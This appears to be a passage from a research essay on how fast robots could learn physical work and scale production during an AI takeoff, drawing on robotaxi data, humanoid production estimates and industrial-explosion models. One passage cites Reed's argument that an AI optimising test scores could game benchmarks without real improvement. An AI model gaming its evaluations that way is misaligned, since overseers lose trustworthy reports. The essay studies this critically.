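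Regulation can also limit the number of cars directly. An older RAND paper describes an American rule that let a manufacturer sell 2,500 vehicles a year under each exemption from federal safety standards. At that rate, putting a million exempt cars on the road would take 400 years, or ten years at the 100,000 a year that the industry wanted. Tesla has instead self-certified that the Cybercab meets the standards. The federal safety regulator responded with 21 requests for information and gave the company until October 30 to answer.

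Car production does not limit the size of driverless fleets. Tesla delivered 486,532 cars in the third quarter (Tesla, 2026), which is more per day than Waymo has in its entire fleet. Tesla's Texas factory has equipment to build over 125,000 Cybercabs a year, yet the state had registered only 1,107 by late November (Hale, 2026), and riders had spotted fewer than half of those. A company still has to pay for the cars, sensors, depots and staff, and has little reason to do so before the software is ready. Production may be more of a constraint for humanoid robots, because nobody yet builds them at anything like the rate of cars.

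Experts disagree about how much caution is reasonable. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* describes a scenario in which cars only 10% safer than people go on sale in 2020, improve in use and save an estimated 1.1 million lives by 2070. But nobody could have proved such a small advantage beforehand, because by Kalra and Paddock's formula it would take about 51 billion miles of driving, or more than five years for the million-car fleet. Reimer sets a much stricter standard for robotaxis and says that companies that want to expand must be "magnitudes safer" than human drivers. A society that wanted faster deployment could remove much of this delay by accepting weaker proof, but more people could die if the software turned out to be worse than expected.

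### How far driving resembles handling objects

In both driving and handling objects, a policy trained on recordings can do well in ordinary conditions and then fail in rare situations that only a large fleet will encounter. Lian He, who works for a supplier of robot simulations, says in the 虎嗅网 discussion that raising a robot's success rate from 60% to 99.9% still takes many difficult examples and feedback from real use.

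Data are much easier to collect for driving than for other robot tasks, because people already drive, using the same steering wheel and pedals that the software will control. The whole fleet also learns a single task, whereas robots in kitchens and warehouses have to learn thousands. And a car mainly has to avoid touching things, while a robot hand has to touch them with the right force.

Reliability is usually much easier to prove for robots that handle objects than for self-driving cars. Driving RAND's minimum of 275 million miles at 25 mph takes 11 million vehicle-hours. Showing that a robot folds shirts with 99.9% reliability takes about 170 robot-hours. A badly folded shirt does little harm, so developers don't need to rule out failures that occur once in a hundred million attempts. They could therefore validate and release many versions of a laundry robot in the time it takes to validate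 and release one version of a self-driving car.

The difference shrinks when a mistake can injure someone. A robot that lifts patients out of bed might need a level of safety closer to a car's, and its developers would have to prove that it is safe in homes and hospitals, which vary far more than marked roads. Robots in fenced-off factories could avoid most of that delay, so the record of self-driving fleets is a better guide to how quickly robots could take over nursing than to how quickly they could start building other robots.

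## Production figures: how fast can the number of robots grow?

A fleet can gather experience in parallel only once somebody has built it. Carmakers already build far more cars than driverless services can use, but general-purpose robots are scarce. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a study for Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate that manufacturers built about 16,000 humanoids in 2025.

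Suppose robots needed 877 million hours of experience, the size of Goldberg's 100,000-year gap, and each of N robots worked 20 hours a day. Collecting it would take

$$t = \frac{877{,}000{,}000}{20\,N} \text{ days}$$

| Robots | Time to collect 877 million robot-hours |
|---|---|
| 16,000 | 7.5 years |
| 200,000 | 7 months |
| 1 million | 44 days |

These times assume that every hour provides varied, useful experience and that robots never wait for a new policy. With the 30 two-day rounds from the earlier example, a million robots would need 104 days instead of 44. Ten million would still need 64 days, so beyond about a million, more robots would do little to speed up learning.

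### How many robots there are

Humanoids are the smallest category in Denain and Rivière's estimates, and the fastest-growing.

| Type | Built in 2025 | Doubling time, 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |

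Counts of humanoid robot shipments for 2026 vary widely. *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) gives one research firm's count of 19,100 shipped worldwide in the first half of the year and another's of more than 22,000. *IDC* (Gasgoo, 2026) reports a third firm's figure of nearly 25,000. *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (廖, 2026) reports a Chinese industry body's count of more than 40,000 from China alone.

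Part of the disagreement may come from what each group counts. The manufacturer Unitree built 5,716 humanoids in 2025, shipped 5,511 and booked sales of 5,215. Those differences are too small to explain a twofold gap, but the definition of a humanoid could matter more. For example, Unitree's total of about 18,000 humanoids by August 2026 excludes wheeled machines, according to Gasgoo's *Unitree Robotics rolls out around 18,000 humanoid robots to date* (2026).

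If production had kept doubling every six months, factories would have built about 21,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026, which fits the three lower counts. But Denain and Rivière distrust the trend because growth is easy from such a small base and most buyers want humanoids for research or marketing.

Counting only humanoids understates how many machines could gather experience of handling objects, since that doesn't require legs. Physical Intelligence's shirt-folding policy controls two arms, and the arms built in 2025 would make 285,000 such pairs. Working 20 hours a day, they could collect 877 million hours of experience in about five months. Somebody would first have to outbid the electronics and car factories that buy most arms, then add cameras and grippers.

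### Production after a surge in demand

Denain and Rivière then ask how fast production could grow if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work. They compare the factor by which annual production grew each year before and after earlier surges in demand. The last column shows the second factor divided by the first.

| Product | Yearly multiple before | Yearly multiple after | Acceleration |
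|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | 1.0 | 4.65 | 4.7 |
| Small piloted drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

They use a range of 1.4 to 2.2, which leaves out the fastest and slowest cases. Their scenario starts at the end of 2027, with factories making 200,000 humanoids a year and output doubling every nine months, or multiplying by 2.5 a year. Three years of accelerated growth give

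$$200{,}000 \times (2.5 \times 1.4)^3 \approx 9 \text{ million}, \qquad 200{,}000 \times (2.5 \times 2.2)^3 \approx 33 \text{ million}$$

which is close to their own range of 10 to 30 million a year. The comparison is loose. Wartime governments could order car factories to make tanks, while robot makers would have to persuade investors, though the profits from replacing human labor might attract far more money than any of these surges did.

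An estimate based on what a robot maker needs is lower. A new factory takes 6 to 9 months to build in China with unlimited funding, and two years or more in most Western countries, though a car plant there can be converted in 6 to 10 months. Making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas, 40,000 construction workers, and 40,000 to 120,000 operating staff. This calculation relies on an American robot factory reaching 60% of its target of 10,000 humanoids a year. The factory now makes between 150 and 500.

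Most robot parts are plentiful, but precision reducers are scarce. These are the gears between a motor and a joint that convert fast, weak rotation into slow, strong rotation. Denain and Rivière's typical humanoid has six planetary reducers in joints such as the thighs. The world makes about three million of these a year, enough for 500,000 humanoids if no other industry used any. Another type, used in elbows, sets the same limit. Complex hands could triple the number of reducers each robot needs, but warehouse work and light manufacturing may not require such hands.

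Reducer makers can expand because their work doesn't need the clean rooms or nanometre precision of chipmaking. Denain and Rivière expect output to at least quadruple by 2030 on current plans, and think it could grow 10 to 30 times after a surge in demand. Combining the limits on factories and parts, they conclude that the world could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. They consider 5 to 10 million plausible, and think more than 15 million would require things to go unusually well.

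Much of 2028 would go to building factories in this scenario. If output stayed at 200,000 humanoids that year, those robots alone could collect 877 million hours of experience in seven months. But a robot working 20 hours every day could replace at most about three and a half full-time workers, so all 200,000 would replace at most about 700,000 of the billions of people who do physical work. Production therefore limits how fast robots can transform work much more than it limits how fast they can learn.

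Denain and Rivière assume that human engineers, managers and factory workers run the expansion. They don't model how a superintelligent AI might organize it, and they mostly leave out robots that help build other robots.

### Robots that pay for more robots

A useful robot earns money that its owner can spend on more robots, and it records data as it works. Better data make the next robots more useful, which attracts more customers. The speed of this loop depends on how long a robot takes to pay for itself. As a simple model, that time in years is

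$$T = \frac{P}{365\,h\,(q\,w - c)}$$

where P is the robot's price, h its working hours per day, w the hourly cost of a human worker, q the robot's output per hour as a share of that worker's, and c the hourly cost of supervision, repairs and power.

Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, gives the optimistic case. A $30,000 robot that does the work of a $30-an-hour employee around the clock, with no other costs, pays for itself in six weeks. If the robot is half as productive as the employee, works 16 hours a day and costs $10 an hour to supervise and maintain, it takes about a year to pay for itself. If it is only a third as productive, it earns just enough to cover these hourly costs and never pays for itself.

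The start-up problem arises because customers want robots that are already fairly competent. Investors can cover the losses for a while. By the end of November 2026, venture funding for humanoid companies that year was more than twice the previous full-year record, according to *Investors have put nearly $12 billion into humanoid robots this year* (Lichtenberg, 2026). A million robots at $30,000 each would cost $30 billion, not counting the cost of the people to run them.

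Data collection can also create demand for robots before they are useful for anything else. 廖 reports that the manufacturer UBTECH has orders from centres that gather robot data as well as from factories and logistics companies. Its robots have sorted, assembled and inspected parts on trial production lines.

Companies can also start with a job that robots can already do. Lichtenberg describes Dexory, a British company whose tall wheeled robots scan warehouse shelves. Logistics companies such as Maersk and DHL pay for a live record of their stock, and the robots collect data on every round. But these robots scan pallets without handling them, so robots can learn little about grasping from the recordings. Andrei Danescu, Dexory's chief executive, also warns that demonstrations are easy to stage and the real test is a year or two of operation across a hundred sites.

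### How fast could a robot industry double?

In Forethought's essay on the industrial explosion, Davidson and Hadshar describe three stages: AI directing human workers, fully autonomous robot factories, and nanotechnology, in which very small machines build a wide range of structures.

They estimate that having AI direct human workers could by itself raise physical output about tenfold. Workers would become twice as productive, firms would become three times as productive, and twice as many people would do manual work. But the threefold gain assumes that average firms could catch up with the best ones, which may be ahead partly because they have better equipment. A new manager could not supply that equipment quickly.

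Davidson and Hadshar estimate the initial doubling time for autonomous factories in two ways. One compares manufacturers' physical capital with the value they add each year. In 2022, US manufacturers held about $2.10 of physical capital for each dollar of value they added that year. If all that value became new capital, the stock would double in about two years. They think better management by AI could make doubling two to four times as fast, which brings the estimate to a year or less. That adjustment is a judgement, and the ratio leaves out the mines and power stations that factories depend on.

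The other estimate starts from a humanoid that costs $100,000 and does $240,000 of work a year, so it pays for itself in five months. Building new factories quickly would raise the doubling time to one or two years, and cheap AI labor would bring it back down to about one year. Davidson and Hadshar give this estimate less weight because wages show what a robot can earn today, but not how long it takes to produce another robot and its share of a new factory. In one appendix they conclude that the first doublings would probably take a few years.

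Growth should speed up as manufacturers gain experience and robots become easier to make. Davidson and Hadshar expect the number of robots to double between one and five times before the growth rate itself doubles. If it takes three doublings, and the first takes a year, the growth rate would double in a little over two years. They argue that the number of robots might eventually double in days or weeks, as some insect populations do. Even if they are right, little of this acceleration would happen within the first year.

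Binder, who works for Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), includes the mines and power stations in a more detailed calculation, *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026). It uses US government tables of what each of 398 industries buys from the others. If every industry grows at the same rate g and nobody consumes anything, output has only three uses:

$$x = A\,x + D\,x + g\,K\,x$$

Here x is the output of each industry, A gives the materials used up per dollar of output, D the spending needed to replace worn-out equipment, and K the equipment and buildings needed. The calculation finds the mix of industries that allows the highest g.

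Suppose an economy has a single industry, which spends 50 cents of each dollar of output on materials and 5 cents on replacing worn-out equipment. That leaves 45 cents for expansion. If a dollar of annual output requires 75 cents of capital, the growth rate g is 0.45/0.75, or 0.6 a year, and the economy doubles in ln 2/0.6, or about 1.2 years.

Binder starts with free labor and then adds one complication at a time. The results below are for factories that run day and night with normal stops for maintenance.

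| Complication added | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| None (free labor) | 0.85 | 0.8 years |
| Cost of robots and computing | 0.79 | 0.9 years |
| Costlier mining and energy | 0.70 | 1.0 years |
| Delays in construction and delivery | 0.59 | 1.2 years |
| Consumption of part of the output | 0.32 | 2.2 years |

Robots make up a small part of the capital in such an economy, so their price matters little. If robots and computing cost ten times as much, the doubling time rises only from 0.9 to 1.5 years, before accounting for the last three complications.

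The calculation's weakest assumption for judging takeoff speed is that robots can already do all the work. Binder confirmed in a reply to a reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* that the calculation assumes the necessary research is finished. It therefore cannot show how long physical learning would take, only what could happen afterward. The same reader suggested that advanced chip factories might be a bottleneck. Binder doubted this because chips are a small share of the capital required, but had not investigated it in detail.

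The yearly doubling also requires machinery to rise from about 1% of the economy's output to 17%, and construction from 5% to 20%. In the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder starts from today's economy instead and estimates how soon energy production could double, since every industry needs energy. With realistic construction delays and some consumption, the first doubling takes four to five years and the next takes roughly two more. The number of robots passes 20 million around the fourth year.

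These figures could be too cautious because they assume every industry keeps its current methods. The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* argues that growth would be faster if companies redesigned production for robot workers, for example by removing equipment that exists only for people. But with current methods, industry would not start doubling every year until several years after full automation, too late to complete a fast takeoff.

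### Hardware needs its own dependent rounds

The calculations so far assume that a suitable robot design already exists. Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots* argues that present designs are not good enough for all human work, however good the software is. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, while two robot hands mentioned in the article have 17 and 94 touch sensors. An average man can lift about 20 kg with each hand, compared with 9 kg for the hand of NASA's Robonaut 2 and 4 kg for a well-known hand from Shadow Robot. The gap in touch is very large, although some of these robot hands are old and many jobs don't need nanometre-scale sensitivity to texture.

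Improving a robot hand also takes repeated rounds of work, each of which depends on the one before. Engineers design a part, build it, use it until it wears or breaks, and then revise the design. Suppose design takes two weeks, building takes four, and wearing the part out takes four, so a team completes about five rounds a year. If AI cut design to a few minutes, the team would complete six.

Laboratories can test many designs at once, which helps when they already know what the options are. They can also run one part day and night. A robot finger that would work eight hours a day for a year has to survive 2,920 hours of use, which takes four months of continuous testing. Testing a thousand copies at once would reveal rare faults, but would still take four months. Higher loads can speed up wear, but engineers then have to show that the part fails the same way it would in normal use.

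The magazine's examples come from a programme at ARIA, a British government agency that funds ambitious research. *Robotic Dexterity* (Read, 2024), the programme's founding document, set a goal of transforming robotic manipulation within five years. ARIA has since funded 26 teams to work in parallel on artificial muscles, touch-sensitive skins, complete hands and software for designing them. One project, described in *ARIA Robot Dexterity*, has three years to develop a hand that is driven by artificial muscles and that other researchers can evaluate.

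By December 2026, the programme had a budget of £94 million. According to ARIA's *Robot Dexterity*, it had supported major advances in components, and the agency was paying teams to combine them into complete systems for use in the field. These timescales reflect human researchers with limited budgets, so advanced AI could be faster. But they show that a good artificial muscle or skin needs further building and testing before it becomes part of a working hand.

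Better simulation could remove some rounds, and several of ARIA's teams are working on it. Inference Magazine expects AI to help most with discovering materials and arranging sensors, but developers will still need real prototypes to see how a material holds up after a month of intense use. A new hand can also make old training data less useful, because a policy that learned to close two rigid fingers needs retraining to control soft ones. Developers can do only part of that retraining in simulation, because contact is hard to simulate.

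### What people can already do with existing robots

A robot's body is good enough for a job if a person can do the job by operating the robot remotely. This test separates hardware limits from software limits, and Binder thinks much existing hardware passes. People have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s, and they also use remotely operated machines to build underwater structures and perform surgery. Amputees farm and weld with a split hook, which has two rigid fingers and no sense of touch. An AI that could pilot robots as well as people do could start with machines like these.

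Read disputes this reasoning. People are very good at working around bad hardware, so an operator's success may reflect the human brain's abilities more than the robot's. Software might need a lot of expensive computing to compensate in the same way, when a better hand would make the task easy. This is a strong argument for improving hands, but it bears more on what the task would cost than on whether a robot could do it. If advanced AI adapts as well as people do, the operator's success is good evidence that the AI could succeed too.

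Neither Binder nor Read estimates how many jobs people could do through existing robots. Read's survey of possible uses suggests that the number varies greatly by sector. Warehouses and recycling plants are fairly predictable and offer much scope for automation. Homes are far less predictable, and Read calls even assisting with personal care, such as lifting and dressing people, exceptionally challenging. An industrial explosion depends mainly on construction, machining and assembly, so robots' weak hands may delay robot carers longer than robot factories.

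Companies could settle much of this before the necessary AI exists by having people operate today's robots in thousands of jobs at once. An hour's trial would show whether a robot can do a job at a useful speed, but it would take months of use to find out whether its hands would last a year.

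## Whether faster-learning AI would remove the bottleneck

The experiments and fleet records so far come from robots using today's learning methods, which require far more experience than a person needs. If a takeoff began with AI inventing better methods, robots using them might learn much faster.

Tom Davidson gives a detailed version of this argument in Forethought's essay on data bottlenecks. It has four premises:

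1. A software intelligence explosion needs little new physical data. Progress comes from getting the same ability out of less computing and less data, and researchers can reuse the same data in every experiment.
2. The explosion will produce AI that learns from as little real-world experience as a person does, or less.
3. These learning methods will work on physical tasks, even if AI develops them mostly on digital ones.
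4. Companies can gather the remaining real-world data in months.

Davidson's guess is that AI in competitive industries will then learn to automate most work within a year of the software explosion.

That year starts when the explosion ends, but a fast takeoff has to fit both periods into about a year. In one illustration, Davidson supposes that the explosion takes six months to go from human-level to somewhat superhuman AI, and another six weeks to reach superintelligence. Adding the full year brings the total to nearly 20 months. The total would be shorter if the phases overlapped, and data collection could start early, because people can record themselves at work before the AI that will learn from the recordings exists.

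### Four months of recordings

In Davidson's example, 1,000 people in each job record their screens and wear head cameras, which would give AI 300 years' worth of experience of that job within four months. The arithmetic is right, since 4,000 months is 333 years, but these are working years. At 160 hours a month, the recordings would total 640,000 hours, or 73 years of continuous experience.

That is still more than the half a million hours of recordings that Generalist had for all tasks when it introduced GEN-1. Covering a thousand occupations would take a million people, who would record 640 million hours in four months, nearly three-quarters of Goldberg's "data gap". According to *The AI industrial explosion part 5*, another instalment of Binder's series, even the hardest machine-operating jobs take people at most several thousand hours to master. A learner as efficient as a person would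 therefore have roughly a hundred times the data it needed.

But experience recorded from many people in parallel leaves out some of what one person learns over many years. A roofer with 20 years' experience has seen which of their early repairs leaked. A four-month recording can't show how a repair made in spring holds up the next winter. Recording people as they inspect old repairs would recover part of this knowledge, if someone knows how the original work was done.

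The recordings would also mostly show experts succeeding, so they would contain few of the learner's own mistakes. AgiBot's phone-packing policy nearly always failed after training on demonstrations alone, and needed coaching and practice to become reliable. A learner as good as a person would learn more from watching, but people also have to practice afterward, and the four months cover only the watching.

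Davidson acknowledges that AI may learn some jobs more slowly. If only one person does a particular job, the AI has to shadow that person. Companies may also refuse to share data that give them an advantage over competitors. Davidson expects many to agree for a very high price, or on condition that the resulting AI works only for them. Exclusive deals would slow learning because each AI would have only one company's data. Distrust, opposition from employees or legal restrictions might prevent even these deals. The one-year estimate applies to competitive industries because companies there can't delay for long once a rival has adopted AI.

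### Less data, but how many rounds?

Davidson estimates that language models train on 100,000 to a million times as many tokens as a person processes in a lifetime. He doesn't think better training from scratch will necessarily close this gap, but he expects some combination of methods to do so. AI could learn during use by building up knowledge in its working memory, or practice on data it generates from a few real examples. Companies could also search for entirely new approaches.

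*Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* attributes part of the gap to unfair comparisons. A teenager learns to drive in a few dozen hours, but only after nearly two decades of seeing, moving and predicting what other people will do. The essay describes a 2018 experiment by Dubey and colleagues, who changed a simple video game so that its objects no longer looked like ladders, keys or enemies. With the main visual cues hidden, people took over 20 minutes to finish the game instead of under two.

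Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied that people still learn faster than AI in a fair comparison. No known algorithm could spend 18 years exploring virtual worlds, watching videos and reading, and then learn to drive in 30 hours. Byrnes argued that if one existed, somebody would already have used it, because it would have been much easier than what Waymo and Tesla have done. The essay gave a 60% chance that a much larger version of an existing game-playing method would learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving. Two thousand cars could record that much driving in nine hours. But the model would need over a thousand times as much memory as Tesla's current onboard computer has, so efficient learning may be possible in a data centre well before it fits inside a robot.

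Even very large gains in sample efficiency remove only part of the calendar time. In the earlier time model, a skill took a million robot-hours and 30 rounds of two days each, and 1,000 robots learned it in 110 days. If the learner became a thousand times as efficient, the fleet could collect the experience in about an hour. The rounds would still take 60 days, so the total would fall by less than half.

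Faster learning could matter more by shortening the rounds. A person who drops a shirt can try a different grip immediately, without waiting two days for retraining. AI that learned this way could cut a round to the length of one attempt, and thirty 200-second folds take only 100 minutes. Generalist's one-shot tests are an early sign of this, and Koetsier's *Teaching robots like humans* describes a method from Imperial College London that taught a robot 1,000 tasks in 24 hours from single demonstrations. However, Davidson's premises give little indication of the number of rounds, and faster learning can't shorten a round whose result is slow to appear. If a robot finger has to survive four months of continuous use, only three tests can be run in a row in a year.

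### Whether learning methods carry over to physical work

Davidson distinguishes a trained network from the method that trained it, which can work on a wider range of tasks. A network trained on chess plays Go badly, but the same learning method, AlphaZero, mastered both games. The Transformer, a network design that researchers developed for text, also works for images, sound and robot control. Human learning evolved on the savanna, yet people can now learn string theory. Companies could search for general learning methods more deliberately than evolution did, by developing a method on some digital tasks, testing it on very different ones and a few physical ones, and revising it until it transferred well.

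These examples are good evidence that a learning method can work in a new domain, but weaker evidence about how much data it will need. AlphaZero trained on 40 million games against itself, a figure Byrnes cites in the discussion of the sample-efficiency essay. It could play so many because a computer can apply the rules of chess or Go perfectly, and nobody has a simulator that exact for cloth. Transformers do control robots, but developers still pre-train them on hundreds of thousands of hours of recordings.

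Testing new robot-learning methods is also slower. Inference Magazine points out that a company can check an automated AI researcher's improvements entirely inside a computer, but needs real robots to check a new method of robot learning. With enough robots, it could test many methods at once. A thousand robots could run even the large comparison that included LingBot-VLA in little more than an hour. The delay would come from successive redesigns, because each one has to wait for the previous results.

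In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) doubts that this process would work at all. Goodhart's law holds that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure, so an AI inside a data centre could keep raising its test scores without getting better at the real work. Reed's example is a well-known programming benchmark, where human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept.

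Reed also objects that better sample efficiency doesn't help when the relevant data don't exist, which is often the case. Programmers leave their code behind, but most other workers leave only descriptions and advice, so training on their writing is like learning chess from commentary without the games. A simulator can't provide data on what customers or voters want either, because their preferences become known only when they make choices. Reed compares an AI that learned in a simulator to a player of the board game Twilight Imperium who spends weeks on a strategy and finds it useless five minutes into a twelve-hour game.

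This argument is stronger for running a company than for manual work. A thousand people wearing head cameras would produce the kind of record that Reed says is missing, and a robot can often tell right away whether a shirt is folded or a screw has gone in. Reed also expects the missing data to become available as companies deploy AI throughout the economy. Deployment is laborious, but it can happen in thousands of workplaces at once. For manual work, then, the two positions differ mainly over how long deployment would take.

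### The teleoperation argument

Some forecasters think that sufficiently capable AI could skip most robot training. People can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot by remote control within hours, so an AI that learns as well as a person should be able to do the same. In *Four ways learning econ makes people dumber re future AI*, Byrnes defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI capable of founding companies, doing research, learning new skills and "using arbitrary teleoperated robots after very little practice".

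There is fairly good evidence that robot hardware is already capable. Karol Hausman of Physical Intelligence says in Sequoia Capital's *Training General Robots for Any Task* that robots could clean an entire house more than a decade ago if a person operated them. His company has a commercial interest in the claim that intelligence is the missing part, but videos of such robots are evidence regardless of that interest. An answer to *Are robotics bottlenecked on hardware or software?* predicts that cheap AI with a human operator's skill would make robots so profitable that billions would exist within a few years. That is unlikely because production would have to grow much faster than expected. At 30 million robots a year, the top of Denain and Rivière's range, the first billion would take 33 years.

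Few companies pay people in low-wage countries to operate robots remotely, which is surprising if the hardware is so capable. Wages can't be the whole explanation, so the robots may be too slow, fragile or expensive for most jobs. Better AI would help with speed and breakages, but only partly with cost.

Reaction time is another difficulty. The shirt-folding policy from Physical Intelligence sends a command every 20 milliseconds, which is too fast for large models. Engineers can instead have the large model choose what to do while a smaller, faster program controls the motors. In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) tested language models at several levels of control, from direct motor commands to more abstract instructions. *Robot-Use Agents* (2026) argues that the familiar weaknesses of language models, including slow responses and poor spatial understanding, are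 starting to disappear in models such as Fable and Astra. If so, these models could use any robot with an internet connection.

Fast control may also suit parallel learning particularly well. The fifth part of *The AI industrial explosion* notes that a grasp or small adjustment takes only a second or two, so a fleet or a simulator can try vast numbers of them. Short trials also shorten the rounds that depend on earlier results.

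Touch is harder to replace. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argues that humanoids make economic sense only if they handle objects as well as people do, and that today's designs won't learn to do so because they lack anything like the hand's sense of touch. Binder replies that people with numbed fingertips become clumsy but can still hold a glass full to the brim. Robot makers are similarly trying to use vision in place of touch. Benjie Holson, a roboticist who publishes challenge tasks for robots, told Scientific American that two companies put cameras on their robots' wrists so that the robots can judge force from how their rubber fingers bend. He considers it an open question whether cameras are enough. Physical Intelligence demonstrated most of his first set of challenges within months of their publication, using cameras and simple grippers, but nobody has yet completed a harder set.

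Human operators also bring a lifetime of experience with their own bodies. They already know that a full cup is heavy and a towel will sag, so they only have to learn how the controls move the arm. Their few hours of practice are closer to post-training than to learning from scratch. An AI would need some equivalent of that experience, but developers could supply it once, from recordings made in parallel, and copy the result to every robot. GEN-1.5's pre-training took eight months, which suggests that this shared stage could take longer than learning to control any particular machine.

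The teleoperation argument therefore assumes AI that learns as generally as people do, but it doesn't show that a software explosion would produce such AI. Reed expects AI's abilities to stay very uneven, because systems so far have become good at what they practice. An AI that surpassed every human programmer but had rarely practiced spatial tasks might still be a poor robot operator.

### How much can a learner infer from little data?

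This disagreement reflects an older one about how far intelligence can replace evidence. In the essay *That Alien Message* (2008), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky imagined a civilization of very clever people working out the physics of another universe from a trickle of images. He claimed that a superintelligence with a webcam would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the time it had seen the third frame of a video of a falling apple.

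The blogger titotal disputed this in *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023), arguing that many simpler theories would fit so few images. A rough calculation supports the objection. At the Earth's surface, general relativity corrects Newton's theory by about one part in a billion, which is about a nanometre for an apple that falls a metre and far too little for a webcam to detect. Yudkowsky had said only that the AI would consider general relativity, not that it would favor it, but a robot has to know which hypothesis is true before it grips something fragile.

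A clever learner can still reduce the number of trials by choosing them well. Suppose a robot must find the weakest grip that will hold a new part, out of M = 1,024 equally likely settings, and each trial shows only whether the grip held. With k robots testing different settings at once, the number of rounds needed is

$$R = \lceil \log_{k+1} M \rceil$$

One robot can halve the remaining range with each trial and finish in ten rounds. Thirty-one robots need two rounds, and 1,023 robots need one. Knowledge from handling similar materials also reduces the number of rounds. If it lets the AI narrow the range to 32 settings, one robot needs five rounds and 31 robots need one.

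In this example, both intelligence and extra robots reduce waiting because the question is clear from the start. Both help less when the next question depends on the last result. If the part's coating peels off under the correct grip, the robots have to start a different investigation. An AI that anticipated peeling could have tested several coatings on the first day, so better reasoning can save some rounds of testing by letting the AI run more of the possible follow-up experiments in advance. Nobody has measured how many such surprises remain in ordinary physical jobs.

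### The speed of the outside world

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei argued that cells, animals and hardware run at fixed speeds, and that many experiments have to be done in sequence. A large project may therefore have a minimum duration, however intelligent the AI that runs it. Amodei still expected AI to compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten, partly because intelligence can find ways around slow experiments.

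A tenfold speed-up would turn ten years of robot development into one and thirty years into three, so whether it permits a fast takeoff depends on how much work is left. Robot experiments are also often much quicker than biological ones, since folding a shirt takes minutes and growing a cell culture takes days or weeks. Amodei's limit matters most for tasks whose results take months to appear, such as construction and testing hardware for wear.

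The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that safety requirements slowed the development of self-driving cars. Better software let the cars drive in more realistic conditions, which produced better data and then better software. AlphaZero went through a similar loop in hours, but the cars took more than two decades because developers could safely expand driving only so much in each cycle. Adding more cars could not have removed this delay, because safety also limited how many could be on the road.

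The best argument against a bottleneck is that many robots can fail safely. A factory can put a robot behind a fence and let it drop a thousand parts. A more efficient learner would also need fewer miles or attempts to become competent. But proving it reliable would take just as much evidence, because that depends on how rare the failures are, not on how the machine learned. Developers could do less road testing only if they trusted other evidence, such as simulation, or accepted more risk.

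Praveen Selvaraj and Ville Kuosmanen, whose company is building a robot fleet for other developers to use, raise another objection in *Accelerating Robotics at Software Speed*. They argue that better AI helps write the code for its successor, but a better robot doesn't design or train the next robot. The one small exception they allow is that a fleet's experience can train the next model, but robots collect it in real time.

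This is true of robots, but in a takeoff, AI in data centres would do the designing, and robots would only have to build and test the designs. The robots could also build more robots. *When will AI transform the physical world?*, by Davidson and his colleague Will MacAskill, discusses why the case for self-reinforcing growth may be stronger for physical industry than for software, though industrial doubling times would make the first cycles slow. Selvaraj and Kuosmanen's objection is strongest early on, when there are few robots and people still maintain them. A robot has hundreds of moving parts and can stop working if any one fails, so a long series of experiments needs a lot of repair work.

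### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

Davidson's argument depends on a software explosion happening in the first place. Forethought gives a rough calculation of how it might start. If AI multiplies the amount of thinking that goes into research by ten, and thinking accounts for about half of progress while computing power accounts for the rest, software progress becomes

$$10^{0.5} \approx 3.2$$

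times as fast. Because software is only part of AI progress, the overall speed-up would be about twofold.

Progress can keep accelerating only if a quantity usually called r is above 1. Roughly, r is the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles. According to a summary of *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, computing power accounts for about two-thirds of research output. More AI researchers would then raise output only through the remaining third, which cuts the effective value of r about threefold and puts it below 1. Davidson accepts that a shortage of computing power could stop an intelligence explosion, but treats this as separate from a shortage of data.

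The need for better data could still slow an intelligence explosion. Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* argues that progress in algorithms depends on research on data. Until now, companies could use human experts to improve their data, but AI that surpasses those experts will have to create better examples itself. It will also invent techniques that no human textbook or code explains, so it may understand them less well than older ones. Davidson would be surprised if these problems more than doubled the length of the explosion.

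AI already does much of the programming behind its successors. Selvaraj and Kuosmanen cite Anthropic's figures for mid-2026, when Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that the company merged and a typical engineer merged about eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Research as a whole speeds up less than that, because writing code is only part of the work. By Amdahl's law, if writing code took up 30% of a researcher's time and became eight times as fast, the whole job would become only about 1.4 times as fast. Engineers also still directed and reviewed Claude's work, so the figures are weak evidence of how fast research would go without people.

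### Does a takeoff need robots at all?

Forecasters who define takeoff by cognitive ability can largely ignore the physical bottleneck, because AI could surpass people at research without learning physical tasks. If they define it as a transformation of most work, they also have to consider which jobs require physical work.

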